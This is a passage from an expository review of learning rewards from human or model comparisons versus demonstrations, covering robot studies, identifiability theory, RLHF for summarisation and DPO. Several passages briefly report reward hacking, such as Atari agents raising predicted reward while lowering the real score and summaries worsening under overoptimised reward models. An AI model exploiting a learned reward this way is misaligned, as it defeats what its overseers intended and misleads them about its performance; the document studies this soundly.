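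These human results are among the best evidence that judgements alone can set a goal for a physical machine, though the evidence consists of pictures of the flight paths and the paper gives no score for either manoeuvre. Skilled pilots can fly power loops by remote control, so someone could have demonstrated the first manoeuvre, but this method didn't require such a pilot.

#### Did the person agree with the formula?

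Merk and colleagues also report that the human judge's answers agreed with a reward only 60.7 per cent of the time, when tossing a coin would give about 50 per cent. They describe this reward as the hand-written one in the abstract and discussion, but as the learned reward model in the results.

If the first description is right, the program behind the 88.4 per cent would have chosen differently from this person on about four pairs in ten, so a high score from it would be weak evidence that a person would like the flight. If the second is right, the reward model predicted the answers of the person who taught it only a little better than chance, yet the policy trained on it flew loops. This is possible, because many pairs may have been close calls that hardly affected what the drone learned, but it would also mean that the reward model was a poor record of what the person wanted.

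### A language model as the judge

In *LAPP*, Jian, Wei and colleagues replaced human judges with GPT-4o mini, a small language model from OpenAI. The model picks the better of two trajectories without watching clips. For walking tasks, it uses a written description of the desired behaviour and a record of numbers such as the robot's speed, height and tilt and which of its feet are touching the ground. Its choices train a reward model in the usual way, and the fees for one complete training run are about $3.

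The judge's priorities can change during training because the language model is prompted to decide for itself what matters at each stage. When every attempt fails, for example, it may rate a robot that stands up as better than one that lies on the ground.

The main demonstration is a backflip by a simulated Unitree Go2, a commercial four-legged robot. It is a much harder task than the Hopper's flip, because the Go2 has twelve joints instead of three and the simulation uses the real robot's physical properties. Jian and colleagues compared three ways of training it, and report how far the robot rotated backwards:

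- With a hand-written reward alone, it reached 49.0 degrees on average at its furthest point.
- With a reward written by Eureka, the system that has a language model write and revise reward code, it reached 52.8 degrees.
- With the hand-written reward plus the reward learned from GPT-4o mini's answers, it completed the full 360 degrees and landed.

In all three cases, the researchers first trained the robot to jump straight up, then started some of its attempts in mid-air and made its body lighter during training. They restored its normal weight for the test.

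This is an impressive difference, but the agent did observe a reward, because it received the hand-written one throughout. Jian and colleagues also overstate their case when they present the flip as beyond the reach of hand-written rewards. They cite an earlier method that solved it with hand-written rewards, one for each of five stages of the movement. In their own experiment, a single hand-written reward with a modest amount of extra help failed.

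The results on walking style are easier to trust, because the researchers could count footsteps. With a written instruction for quick steps, the robot took 4.54 steps per second, compared with 3.06 for Eureka and 2.78 for the hand-written reward alone. With an instruction for slow steps, it took 1.67 per second, compared with 2.38 for Eureka. On a physical Go2, policies trained this way walked with either of two specified gaits and climbed stairs about 17 centimetres high. Policies trained for the same time with the other two methods often stumbled and fell. Jian and colleagues did not try the backflip on the physical robot.

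*MAPL* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) removed the hand-written reward altogether. GPT-5-mini compares trajectories of a simulated Go2 robot separately on how well it follows the commanded speed, how stable it is and how smoothly it moves. A model learns a score for each criterion, and the reward is a weighted sum of these scores. On flat ground, hills, stairs and obstacles, the robot followed commands at least as well as one trained on an expert's reward with about ten terms. The researchers also compared *MAPL* with a version of *LAPP* without the hand-written reward, and with reward code that a language model wrote from the same prompts.

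Some hand-tuning remained, because Chen and colleagues set the weights of the three criteria themselves and gave smoothness more weight on stairs and obstacles than on other terrain. Their prompts also describe in some detail what to prefer, such as a body that stays very close to a given height.

Both systems require a person to describe the goal in words, but not to recognise it in a video. Their success suggests that a description can sometimes replace a formula. If someone can recognise a goal but not describe it, a language model would have only its own standard for what looks right.

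### How few physical robots there are

Merk and colleagues note that most work on learning from comparisons has stayed in simulation. Their drone and Jian and colleagues' walking robot are exceptions. A third is the four-legged robot in *DAPPER* (Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues, 2025), which learned to walk in simulation before the researchers ran its policies on real hardware.

*DAPPER* addresses the problem of clips too similar in quality to judge. An agent that keeps adjusting one policy produces attempts that resemble each other, so Kadokawa and colleagues train a new policy from scratch after each update of the reward model and compare it with earlier ones. A second network learns from pairs the judge could not choose between, and uses this to select which pairs to show. The researchers report that this needed fewer comparisons than earlier methods, especially when the differences were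 hard to judge.

It is less clear what we can conclude about people from the result. Kadokawa and colleagues describe the answers as human preferences, but Chen and colleagues say *DAPPER* gets its feedback from a vision-language model, which is a language model that also takes images as input.

### Simulated judges and human ones

Programs do most of the judging in this field. *PrefCLM* (2024) notes that most existing studies use a "scripted teacher", another name for a synthetic oracle. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) explain in *B-Pref* that researchers need to test many algorithms quickly, and that relying on people would make this prohibitively slow or expensive. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) likewise uses simulated feedback to make its experiments larger and reproducible.

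These are good reasons for comparing algorithms this way. The trouble starts when researchers treat the results as evidence about learning from people.

*B-Pref* calls perfect simulated answers unrealistic, and many researchers now add mistakes to them. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) studies learning from users with different tastes, using four simulated walking and running robots. Each user is a program with its own set of weights, and the researchers alter 16 or 28 per cent of the answers. Altering answers imitates users who press the wrong key or disagree with each other, but it can't imitate a person who consistently wants something that none of the programs measures, such as a walk that looks natural.

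#### Where their answers differ

*Preference Transformer* (2023) compares people's answers with those of scripted programs. In one task, a four-legged robot has to find its way through a maze. A person could see that the robot in one clip was heading in the right direction, but the program did not detect this and gave the wrong answer. But on easy tasks such as locomotion, existing methods scored higher with the program's answers than with people's. The paper concludes that tests with scripted judges "can generate misleading information".

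*Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) found the opposite for one of the methods it tested, which did much worse with a program's answers than with human ones. Two other methods did about equally well with both. The gap between two methods can therefore depend on whether a person or a program does the judging, and a researcher can't correct for this by assuming that human answers are always worse by a fixed amount.

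*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a single method with both kinds of judge. For the walking and hopping robots, the human answers came from the researchers behind *Preference Transformer*. These are the average scores over five runs:

| Recordings | Program's answers | Human answers |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium to expert | 105.7 | 109.3 |
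| Walker, earlier training | 66.3 | 59.4 |
| Walker, medium to expert | 108.1 | 90.8 |

The average score over all seven sets of recordings was 78.6 with the program and 75.5 with people. Most of this small difference comes from the Walker, where the score fell by 17 points on one set.

An agent trained by human judges can score lower without behaving worse. The score comes from the same hand-written reward that the program uses to judge, so an agent trained by the program is trained on the measure used to score it. When people want something the reward leaves out, their agent can lose points for doing what they asked. This possibility is worth taking seriously because the Walker in *PEBBLE* got full marks for walking on one leg. Or the people may have judged the Walker badly. The scores can't show which explanation is right, but fresh judges could find out by comparing videos of the two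 Walkers without knowing which was which.

#### Who the human judges are

When people do the judging, they are often the researchers themselves. In *LEMUR* (2026), two judges trained a simulated Cheetah. One wanted it to run fast and the other wanted calm movement with little effort, and each answered 200 questions in under half an hour. Agents trained on only one judge's answers either bounded with long strides or crept forward in a crouch, while the new method learned policies that balanced the two preferences. The judges were the paper's authors, just as Christiano and colleagues had judged the backflip themselves nine years earlier. *LEMUR* says the experiment shows that the method is feasible with human feedback, but does not measure how non-experts would behave.

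Researchers know how the learner works, so they may unintentionally avoid answers that would confuse it. The contractors in 2017 didn't know this, but all the tasks they judged had a score.

*Video-Based Optimal Transport* reports a more recent test, in which four people from outside robotics judged four simulated robot-arm tasks, such as opening a door or a drawer. On each task, the score was within two points of the score when a program did the judging. Most people would agree with a program about whether a door is open, so a simulated judge is a reasonable substitute there. It is much less reliable for judging a walk or an acrobatic manoeuvre, where people may care about things that the formula doesn't measure.

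## What does a judgement tell the learner that a demonstration does not?

A demonstration shows the learner one good behaviour, but not how the alternatives compare. Suppose two drivers can each take route A, B or C. The routes are worth 10, 9 and 0 to one driver, and 10, 0 and 9 to the other. Both take route A every day, so a learner that only watches them cannot tell their rewards apart. If the learner asks a driver whether B or C is better, that one answer is enough to tell which of the two sets of rewards the driver has.

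The difference starts to matter when roadworks close route A. It also matters early in training, when all the agent's attempts fail, because a video of a perfect backflip doesn't show which of two failed attempts is closer to a backflip.

The example assumes that the drivers never make mistakes. If they chose each route with a probability proportional to $e^{\text{reward}}$, the driver who values B at 9 would take it on about 27 per cent of days and would almost never take C. An observer who watched for enough days could then work out that B is second best. Demonstrations can therefore contain some of the same information as judgements, but only through the demonstrator's mistakes, and the learner can use it only if it has the right model of those mistakes.

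### Feedback as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, describe comparisons and demonstrations with a single formula. They treat each piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options, in which the person tends to pick options with a higher reward. In a comparison, the options are the two clips on the screen. In a demonstration, they are all the trajectories the person could have performed. The probability of choosing option c from a set C is

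$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c'))}}$$

Here r gives the total reward of a trajectory, and ψ, the grounding function, turns each option into a trajectory. β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. When β is 0 they choose at random, and when it is large they almost always choose the best. If the options are two clips and β is 1, the formula is the Bradley-Terry formula. If the options are all possible trajectories, it is Ziebart and colleagues' model of an imperfect demonstrator.

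The grounding function extends the formula to feedback that isn't a trajectory:

| What the person does | Options | What the learner infers |
|---|---|---|
| Switches the robot off | switch it off, or do nothing | stopping there was better than carrying on |
| Says "avoid the rug" | every instruction they might have given | trajectories that avoid the rug are better on average than those that fit other instructions |
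| Punishes the robot | reward or punish | the person expected something better |
| Writes a reward function | other reward functions they might have written | the behaviour it produces in the training environments is good |

The last row is a more cautious way to use a hand-written reward. The learner treats the reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations they had in mind, rather than as a definition of the goal in every situation.

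Jeon and colleagues point out a trade-off between demonstrations and comparisons. A demonstrator can choose from far more trajectories than anyone could display, but the learner has to guess which ones were available. In a comparison, the learner is given the exact options. If someone steers a robot arm jerkily while demonstrating a task because their controller is too clumsy for smooth movements, a learner that assumes they could have moved it smoothly will conclude that they like jerky movements.

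People may also want a machine to behave differently from how they behave when they demonstrate a task. *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier research suggesting that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they do. A skilled driver would then demonstrate the wrong goal, but could still say which of two clips of the car they preferred.

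The formula can fail for judgements too, if the learner or the researcher is wrong about what people value. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips of robots while the screen showed each clip's total reward. For some pairs, most preferred the clip with the lower total, because behaviour that scores well can still look clumsy or indirect.

### How much one answer can reveal

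Information is measured in bits, and the answer to a yes-or-no question provides one bit when both answers are equally likely. Suppose a robot has 1,024 possible behaviours, each equally likely to be the person's favourite. A perfect demonstration identifies the favourite, so it provides log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. A comparison of two behaviours provides at most one bit.

Suppose a learner is trying to find a person's favourite of 1,024 behaviours by asking them to compare two at a time. If the learner can't infer anything about one behaviour from another, each comparison eliminates only the loser, and finding the favourite takes 1,023 comparisons. But learners can usually generalise. Say the behaviours are hopping speeds, numbered from slowest to fastest, and the person likes a speed less the further it is from their favourite. If they prefer speed 513 to speed 512, their favourite must be in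 the faster half. Each further comparison can halve the remaining speeds, so ten comparisons are enough to find the favourite.

Jeon and colleagues describe the same effect for rewards that are weighted sums of features. Each comparison cuts the space of possible weights in two and discards one side. A demonstration usually discards more, because it makes many such cuts at once. In their example, a robot crosses a grid that contains a rug. If both paths in a comparison end at the goal, the answer can show that the rug is bad but not whether the goal is good. A demonstration shows both, since the person could have taken a path that never reached the goal.

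But the ten bits identify only the favourite. Ranking all 1,024 behaviours takes about 8,770 bits if any order is possible, and a perfect demonstration reveals nothing about the order of the other 1,023.

Comparisons are quick to make, but they convey information slowly. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) puts the rate at a few hundred bits per hour. At three to five seconds per comparison, a person could give 720 to 1,200 answers in an hour, but most convey less than one bit. An answer the learner could have predicted adds little, and mistakes reduce the information in the rest. If 5 per cent of answers are wrong, even the best question yields about 0.71 bits.

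#### Questions that people can answer

The most informative question in theory may be too hard for a person to answer. Bıyık and colleagues imagine an autonomous car that must learn a person's preferred merging speed, which is between 20 and 30 miles per hour. Asking whether the person prefers 24.9 or 25.1 would split the range in half, but hardly anyone could tell the difference. If people dislike speeds above and below their ideal equally, comparing 20 with 30 splits the range at the same point and is usually much easier to answer.

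Their method chooses the question Q with the highest expected information gain:

$$I = H(q \mid Q) - \mathbb{E}_r\big[H(q \mid r, Q)\big]$$

The first term is the robot's uncertainty about the answer q, in bits. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew the person's reward r, averaged over the rewards it considers possible. Suppose the robot gives each answer a 50 per cent chance. The question is worth 1 − 1 = 0 bits if the person would also have to guess, and 1 − 0 = 1 bit if the person would be sure of the answer.

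In volume removal, an established alternative to information gain, the robot looks only for questions whose answers it can't predict. Bıyık and colleagues prove that showing the same clip twice is an ideal question by this standard. They tested both methods with 15 participants in simulation and 12 using a physical robot arm, and the participants found the information-gain questions easier.

The choice of questions can strongly affect how well the system learns the intended reward. In *CRED* (2026), 25 participants answered comparison questions by following instructions that defined a true reward. On a tabletop task, the learned reward had a median correlation of 0.97 with the true one when the paper's own method generated the questions, and 0.75 and 0.51 when two other methods did.

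Judges can also give the learner more information per question by saying how strongly they prefer one clip to the other. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) notes that these graded comparisons have outperformed plain ones in earlier work. A grade gives the learner direct evidence of how much better one clip is than the other, which it otherwise has to infer from how often judges disagree or make mistakes.

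### What unlimited data would leave open

Some uncertainty about the reward would remain even if people answered questions for ever. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) work out how much would remain for several kinds of feedback in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, assuming unlimited data and a person who behaves exactly as the learner expects.

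A reward is partially identifiable if the data narrow it down to a group of rewards but not to a single one. Skalse and colleagues describe each group by the changes that turn one member into another. For example, if the data fix a reward "up to positive scaling", the learner can tell that one outcome is worth twice as much as another, but not whether they are worth 2 and 1 or 200 and 100.

Besides scaling, three kinds of change are important here:

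- **Potential shaping** adds the safe hints that Ng and colleagues described, which cancel out over a run.
- **Redistribution over outcomes** changes what the possible results of an action are worth but keeps their average the same.
- **Optimality-preserving changes** can alter the reward in any way that leaves the same actions optimal in every state.

The last kind is the broadest. A new reward R′ belongs to this class if some function Ψ, which acts as the new value of each state, satisfies

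$$\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[R'(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Psi(s')\big] \le \Psi(s)$$

for every state and action, with equality exactly when the action was optimal under the old reward. For the two drivers, Ψ is 10 at the start and 0 at the destination. Route A must be worth exactly 10, while B and C can have any values below that.

These are the main theorems:

| Unlimited data | What they leave open |
|---|---|
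| The complete policy of a perfect demonstrator | optimality-preserving changes |
| The complete policy of a demonstrator who errs as the learner expects | potential shaping and redistribution over outcomes |
| Comparisons of clips, with Bradley-Terry mistakes | the reward for steps that can never happen |
| Comparisons of whole runs, with Bradley-Terry mistakes | potential shaping with the same potential at every starting state, and the reward for steps the agent can never reach |
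| Comparisons of clips, without mistakes | the scale of the rewards and the reward for impossible steps; in some environments, also any change that keeps the rewards in order and leaves zero at zero |

The first two rows assume that the learner knows what the demonstrator would do in every state, but recordings show this only for the states the demonstrator visits. A perfect demonstrator may never visit many states, and the recordings are consistent with almost any rewards there, as long as those rewards don't make the states worth visiting.

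*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) gives an example of a reward that perfectly fits an imperfect demonstrator's behaviour, namely the logarithm of the probability that the demonstrator takes each action. Under this reward, an action is good simply because the demonstrator takes it often. A learner can therefore explain every demonstration without finding out what the demonstrator was trying to achieve.

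Comparisons of clips rule out many more possible rewards than demonstrations do, because how often a judge makes mistakes shows how large each gap in reward is. But this holds only if the judge compares every pair many times and makes mistakes at exactly the rate the formula predicts. The clips must also differ in length, or the learner can't detect a constant added to the reward at every step. And if the learner doesn't know β, it can't recover the scale of the rewards. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that real people rarely fit such models, and that their theorems don't show how much a small data set reveals.

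### When the ambiguity matters

Ambiguity about the reward is harmless if all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same result. Skalse and colleagues show that most kinds of feedback are enough to find an optimal policy in the environment the data came from. These include trajectories from perfect demonstrators, trajectories from imperfect demonstrators whose errors follow the pattern the learner expects, and comparisons whose errors follow the Bradley-Terry model.

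The exception is comparisons without mistakes when actions have uncertain results. These comparisons give only the order of the outcomes, which doesn't show whether a gamble is worthwhile, as in Knox and colleagues' example of a prize worth 9 or 11. By this measure, a perfect demonstration can be more useful than any number of perfect comparisons.

A demonstration may not show the learner what to do when the environment changes. Suppose the toy robot comes to a gap. It can stop, for a reward of 0, or jump, and it clears the gap half the time. Clearing the gap might be worth 4 and falling in −2, or clearing it might be worth 2 and falling in 0. A jump is worth 1 on average in both cases, so a demonstrator would jump under either reward. On a wet track, the robot clears the gap only one time in ten. A jump is then worth −1.4 on average under the first reward and 0.2 under the second, so the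 robot should stop under the first and jump under the second.

A judge can settle this by comparing a clip of the robot falling in with a clip of it stopping. The judge will tend to prefer the second clip if falling in is worth −2, and will have no preference if it is worth 0.

Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this problem. Wherever the probabilities of an action's outcomes change, demonstrations from the old environment put no limit on what that action might be worth on average in the new one. The result assumes that the reward can depend on the outcome of a step, as it does at the gap. This problem is serious for robots that learn in simulation and then move to the real world, where surfaces and motors behave a little differently. Comparisons don't help either if the new environment allows something that was impossible in the old one, because no clip would have shown it.

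*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) calls partial identifiability the main obstacle to wider uses of learned rewards. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining data sources reduces the ambiguity when each source leaves different aspects of the reward undetermined. But they find that within a single environment, most sources leave similar aspects undetermined, so they suggest collecting data from several environments instead.

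Jeon and colleagues illustrate both ideas with a simulated robot arm that must move efficiently and keep suitable distances from a person and a table. A hand-written reward worked in two training environments, but other rewards that were equally consistent with it produced bad movements in two new ones. After one correction and one comparison, every remaining reward produced the right movement in all four environments.

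### Demonstrations first, comparisons later

Jeon and colleagues let a program choose between asking for a demonstration and asking for a comparison. The program had to learn how much a simulated person liked or disliked the colours in a grid. Demonstrations were better at the start, when the program knew almost nothing, and comparisons were better for refining what it had learned. Using both gave more accurate rewards than demonstrations alone and took fewer questions than comparisons alone. The simulated person never made a mistake, which probably made both kinds of feedback look more effective than they would be with real people.

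Bıyık and colleagues developed DemPref, a method that collects demonstrations first and then asks questions. The robot keeps a probability for each possible set of reward weights. Demonstrations give it a rough starting estimate, and each answer then raises the probability of the weights that made that answer likely. They prove that, when questions are chosen by information gain, this order yields at least as much information as the reverse. A demonstration is equally informative whenever it arrives, but the robot can ask better questions once it has a rough idea of the goal. In simulation, the order made only a small difference.

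A single demonstration saved a fair number of questions. These are the numbers needed to learn the reward equally well in three simulated tasks:

| Task | With one demonstration | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 10 | 30 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 10 | 35 |
| Reaching with a robot arm | 10 | 20 |

More demonstrations did not always help. The robot arm, for which good demonstrations were hard to produce, learned more slowly with three demonstrations than with one.

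Bıyık and colleagues then asked 15 people to teach a physical robot arm to reach a goal while avoiding a block and staying low. Each participant tried two methods: IRL with five demonstrations, and a combined method with one demonstration followed by 15 comparisons. They thought the combined method produced the better robot and would rather use it again. Many had struggled to steer the arm with a keyboard, so their demonstrations were poor. In several cases IRL put too much weight on avoiding the block, and when the block was closer in a new environment, the robot didn't reach for the goal.

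The participants did not find the combined method significantly easier to use, and some complained about waiting roughly 45 seconds for each question. Comparisons do take less physical effort, as expected. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) reports an average physical-demand rating of 3.8 for answering comparisons and 31.7 for correcting a robot arm by moving it by hand, based on separate groups of 12 people.

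#### Exploration in Atari games

Ibarz and colleagues combined demonstrations and comparisons on a larger scale, in nine Atari games. The agent began by imitating recordings of a human player, then trained on a reward model learned from up to 6,800 comparisons. In one version, the program also created comparisons by labelling clips of the human player as better than the agent's early clips.

With about 1,000 comparisons, combining demonstrations and comparisons beat imitation alone in seven of the nine games. Adding demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. But a program made most of the comparisons, so this result mainly means that fewer comparisons were needed.

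Demonstrations helped most in games that require a lot of exploration. In *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, agents trained on comparisons alone made no progress, because a judge can choose only between things the agent has already done. If the agent never makes progress, the judge's choices can't show it the right route, but a human player's demonstration can. Even a fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single game, improved performance significantly.

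The contractors who judged some of the runs seem to have tried to guide the agent by favouring clips in which it explored in particular directions. This instead trapped the agent in repetitive, pointless behaviour.

The demonstrations did harm in *Enduro*, where the human player was relatively poor. The agents surpassed human performance in *Enduro* and *Pong*, which they could not have done by imitation alone. In *Breakout*, the automatic comparisons hurt by teaching the learner to prefer mediocre play, because the recorded player never used the best tactic, tunnelling behind the wall.

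Judgements made during training can also cover behaviour that appears in no earlier recording. Ibarz and colleagues took reward models from successful runs, stopped updating them, and trained new agents on them from scratch. In *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, the new agents did much worse because they found behaviour that raised the predicted reward while lowering the real score. The demonstrator had never played that way, so the recordings included no evidence that it was bad. As with the endless rallies in *Pong*, a judge who was still watching could have marked it down.

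Combining demonstrations and judgements can still waste information. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) criticises methods that compare ranked demonstrations only with each other, as T-REX does. The learner finds out which demonstration is better, but not that all of them may be better than most other things the agent could do.

### Saying which attribute should change

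A comparison shows which clip the judge prefers but not why. If one Hopper jumps higher and the other lands more softly, a judge who picks the second may have liked its landing, its posture or its speed. The learner needs more comparisons to find out which. A judge who can say "land more softly" identifies the attribute directly.

A person can give feedback on features of behaviour instead of particular examples, which *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls descriptive feedback. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* fits it into Jeon and colleagues' framework. A person gives a value to an action in a certain situation, and the learner applies that value wherever the action occurs in that situation, not just in one clip.

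With the method in *Relative Behavioral Attributes* (2022), people ask for more or less of a named attribute until they get the behaviour they want. They don't need to know the right amount in advance, only whether the latest attempt has too much or too little. This keeps some of the advantage of judging over writing a formula, and the learner can also tell from each answer what to change.

The system still needs a way to interpret the words. Speed is easy to measure, but for an attribute such as elegance, someone would first have to supply examples or judgements of elegant and inelegant movements. People may also be unable to name what they like about a behaviour, in which case they can only compare it with another.

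In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) use both comparisons and demonstrations to learn what named values mean in a given setting and how much weight each agent gives them. They tested this in two simulations, one of firefighting and one of route choice on a road network inspired by Shanghai's. The weights were hard to learn in the route task because the values were correlated. If the fastest road is also the quietest, a driver who takes it could care about either speed or quiet. Asking the driver to compare a fast, noisy road with a slow, quiet one would show which matters more.

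## Is judging a behaviour really easier than producing it?

Most people can judge a backflip they could not perform, but it does not follow that judging is always easier than doing. Researchers call the difference in difficulty between producing a good output and checking that an output is good the generation-verification gap. The claim that checking is easier can mean at least three things:

1. A person needs less time, skill or effort to judge an output than to make one.
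2. A computer needs fewer steps to check a solution than to find one.
3. A learner needs fewer examples to learn what counts as good than to learn how to produce it.

Any of these can be true without the others. A viewer can tell at once that a walk looks natural, but a reward model may need hundreds of the viewer's answers to learn to make the same judgement. A computer can check a completed sudoku with a million cells almost instantly, while a person would take weeks and make mistakes. Learning from judgements depends mainly on the first and third claims, although arguments for it often use the second as well.

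### The analogy with P and NP

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei illustrates the gap with sudoku. Solving a puzzle means trying many candidates against the constraints, but checking a finished grid is trivial. Computer scientists make this idea more exact with two classes of yes-or-no problems, P and NP. A computer can solve a problem in P in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. For a problem in NP, it can check a proposed solution that quickly. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that some solutions are easy to check but hard to find.

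A standard example is the Hamiltonian cycle, a route through a network that visits every point exactly once and returns to the start. A computer can check a route by following it and ticking off the points, but to find one in a network of 20 points, it may have to search among about 60 million billion possible orders. Some methods are better than trying them all, but nobody knows one that is fast for every network.

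The analogy with NP can't show that checking is easy in general, because NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. Some things are easier to make than to check. A computer can quickly multiply two large prime numbers, but nobody knows a fast way to confirm that a large number is the product of exactly two primes. The check becomes easy if whoever produced the number also supplies the primes, so the difficulty of checking can depend on whether the producer supplies evidence along with the output.

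The theory is also about how the number of steps grows as problems get larger, which has little to do with how long a person needs to judge a two-second clip. Nobody has defined "a good backflip" precisely enough for it to belong to either class.

The analogy does help to explain one advantage of comparisons. A person can decide which of two delivery routes is shorter by adding up the distances in each, but showing that a route is the shortest possible may be as hard as finding it. Similarly, a judge comparing clips of a flip only has to decide which is better, not whether a better flip is possible.

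### Summaries that people can write and judge

Text is a better test than the backflip of whether people find judging easier than producing, because most people can both write and judge text. *The Future of Facts* (2026) points out that psychologists have long distinguished recall from recognition. Someone who cannot recall Australia's capital may still recognise Canberra in a list.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained language models to summarise posts from Reddit, a discussion site where people often add their own short summary to a long post. The models first learned to imitate these summaries. Paid labellers then compared pairs of summaries of the same post, nearly 65,000 pairs in all, and a reward model learned to predict their choices. Finally, reinforcement learning trained the policy to maximise

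$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{imit}}(y \mid x)}$$

where x is the post, y is the summary, r is the reward model's output, π is the policy and π_imit is the imitation-trained model. The second term penalises the policy for writing summaries that the imitation-trained model would have found much less likely. This keeps it close to the kind of text on which the reward model learned.

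The labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on comparisons to the human-written ones 61 per cent of the time. For an imitation-trained model ten times as large, the figure was 43 per cent. They preferred the summaries of a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on comparisons even more often. Those summaries were longer than the human ones, but the figure was still about 65 per cent after Stiennon and colleagues adjusted for length. The labellers gave full marks for overall quality to 45 per cent of this model's summaries, 23 per cent of the human-written ones and 20 per cent of those from an imitation-trained model of the same size.

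This is good evidence that judgements can take a learner beyond the demonstrations it started with, but weaker evidence that judging is easier than writing. The human summaries came from Reddit users, who had not read the labellers' detailed instructions on what makes a good summary. The comparisons also took thousands of hours, and Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to collect an equivalent amount of high-quality writing, so nobody knows how well a model trained to imitate such writing would have done.

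Judging the summaries was not especially easy either. The researchers agreed with each other on only 73 per cent of the pairs they compared. In an earlier, similar project, labellers had rewarded summaries that the researchers thought were fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues therefore trained their labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored their work throughout. This raised the labellers' agreement with the researchers to 77 per cent.

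The comparisons worked better than a written formula. ROUGE scores a summary by how many words and phrases it shares with a human-written one. Its scores matched the labellers' preferences about 57 per cent of the time on summaries from imitation-trained models, but about 50 per cent on those from models trained on comparisons. Quality also stopped improving sooner, and at a much lower level, when summaries were selected by ROUGE score than when they were selected by the reward model.

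However, the reward model was not a perfect substitute for the labellers. When labellers had improved a summary by shortening it, the reward model scored the improved version higher 63 per cent of the time, while people preferred it 76 per cent of the time. As Stiennon and colleagues trained policies harder against an earlier reward model, the summaries first improved and then got worse, until the ones the reward model rated higher tended to be the ones people liked less.

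### What a reward model can add

The third claim, that good behaviour is easier to learn to judge than to produce, is the hardest to test. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a maze. A learner can work out what counts as success from a few routes that reach the exit without passing through a wall. But to learn a policy from examples, it would need to see the right direction at every junction.

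Swamy and colleagues ask why training a reward model first so often works better for language models than direct methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which don't use one. This is puzzling because the reward model gets all its information about people's preferences from the comparisons, so it can't add any more.

#### Why the detour should gain nothing

Their main theorem makes the puzzle precise. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. For any policy π, they define a reward for a complete output ξ by adding up the logarithms of the probabilities that π gives to its tokens:

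$$r_\pi(\xi) = \sum_h \ln \pi(a_h \mid s_h)$$

where $a_h$ is the next token and $s_h$ is the text so far. They then assume that the reward models and the policies are equally expressive, meaning that every available reward model has this form for some available policy, and every policy supplies one.

The argument has two steps. First, fitting a reward model to the comparisons is now the same search as fitting a policy to them directly, because each candidate reward stands for one candidate policy. If direct training would choose the policy π̂, the best reward model is $r_{\hat\pi}$. Second, reinforcement learning with a bonus for unpredictability produces a policy that gives each output a probability proportional to $e^{r}$. But

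$$e^{r_{\hat\pi}(\xi)} = \prod_h \hat\pi(a_h \mid s_h)$$

which is exactly the probability that π̂ gives to the output. The detour ends at the policy that direct training would have found.

Suppose π̂ gives three possible summaries probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Their rewards are the logarithms of those probabilities, −0.51, −1.20 and −2.30. Reinforcement learning on these rewards recovers the original probabilities. A second theorem gives the same result when training also penalises the policy for departing from a reference model, as long as the best policies are among those available. Both theorems assume that training finds the exact optimum.

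#### Why it helps anyway

Swamy and colleagues then tested this on Stiennon and colleagues' Reddit data, using language models with between 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters. One version applied DPO directly to the human comparisons. The other trained a reward model on the same comparisons, had the policy write 25 summaries of each post, and applied DPO to pairs made up of the summaries that the reward model ranked best and worst. Both versions used the same starting model, optimiser and settings.

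GPT-4o preferred summaries from the version with the reward model 10 to 12 percentage points more often. A round of training with the reward model, using no new human answers, also improved a policy that had already learned directly from the comparisons.

They considered five explanations and found reasons to doubt that any of them was the whole story:

| Proposed explanation | Reason for doubt |
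|---|---|
| The policy's new summaries are valuable in themselves | The reward model labels them, so they contain no new human preferences |
| Direct training controls drift from the reference model less well | The advantage remained when both versions used the same penalty |
| More examples make the search for a good policy easier | Nearly tripling the number of posts barely helped |
| Reward models make better use of varied data | A reward model still improved the directly trained policy when all the data came from one model |
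| Reward models cope better with unfamiliar outputs | They were also more accurate on familiar ones, which itself needs explaining |

One hypothesis is that a reward model for summaries can be simpler than a policy for writing them, and that neural networks tend to need fewer examples to learn simple functions. Training a reward model first finds a fairly simple goal that fits the comparisons. Reinforcement learning then only has to consider policies that are best for some simple goal, whereas training a policy directly on the comparisons means considering all policies, including many that no simple goal would explain.

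After a few comparisons of the toy robot's clips, for example, a policy that always hops right fits the answers, but so does one that hops right everywhere except at one spot that no clip has shown. The goal "further right is better" explains the first policy, while the second would need a goal with an odd exception. A learner that looks for a simple goal first will discard the second policy.

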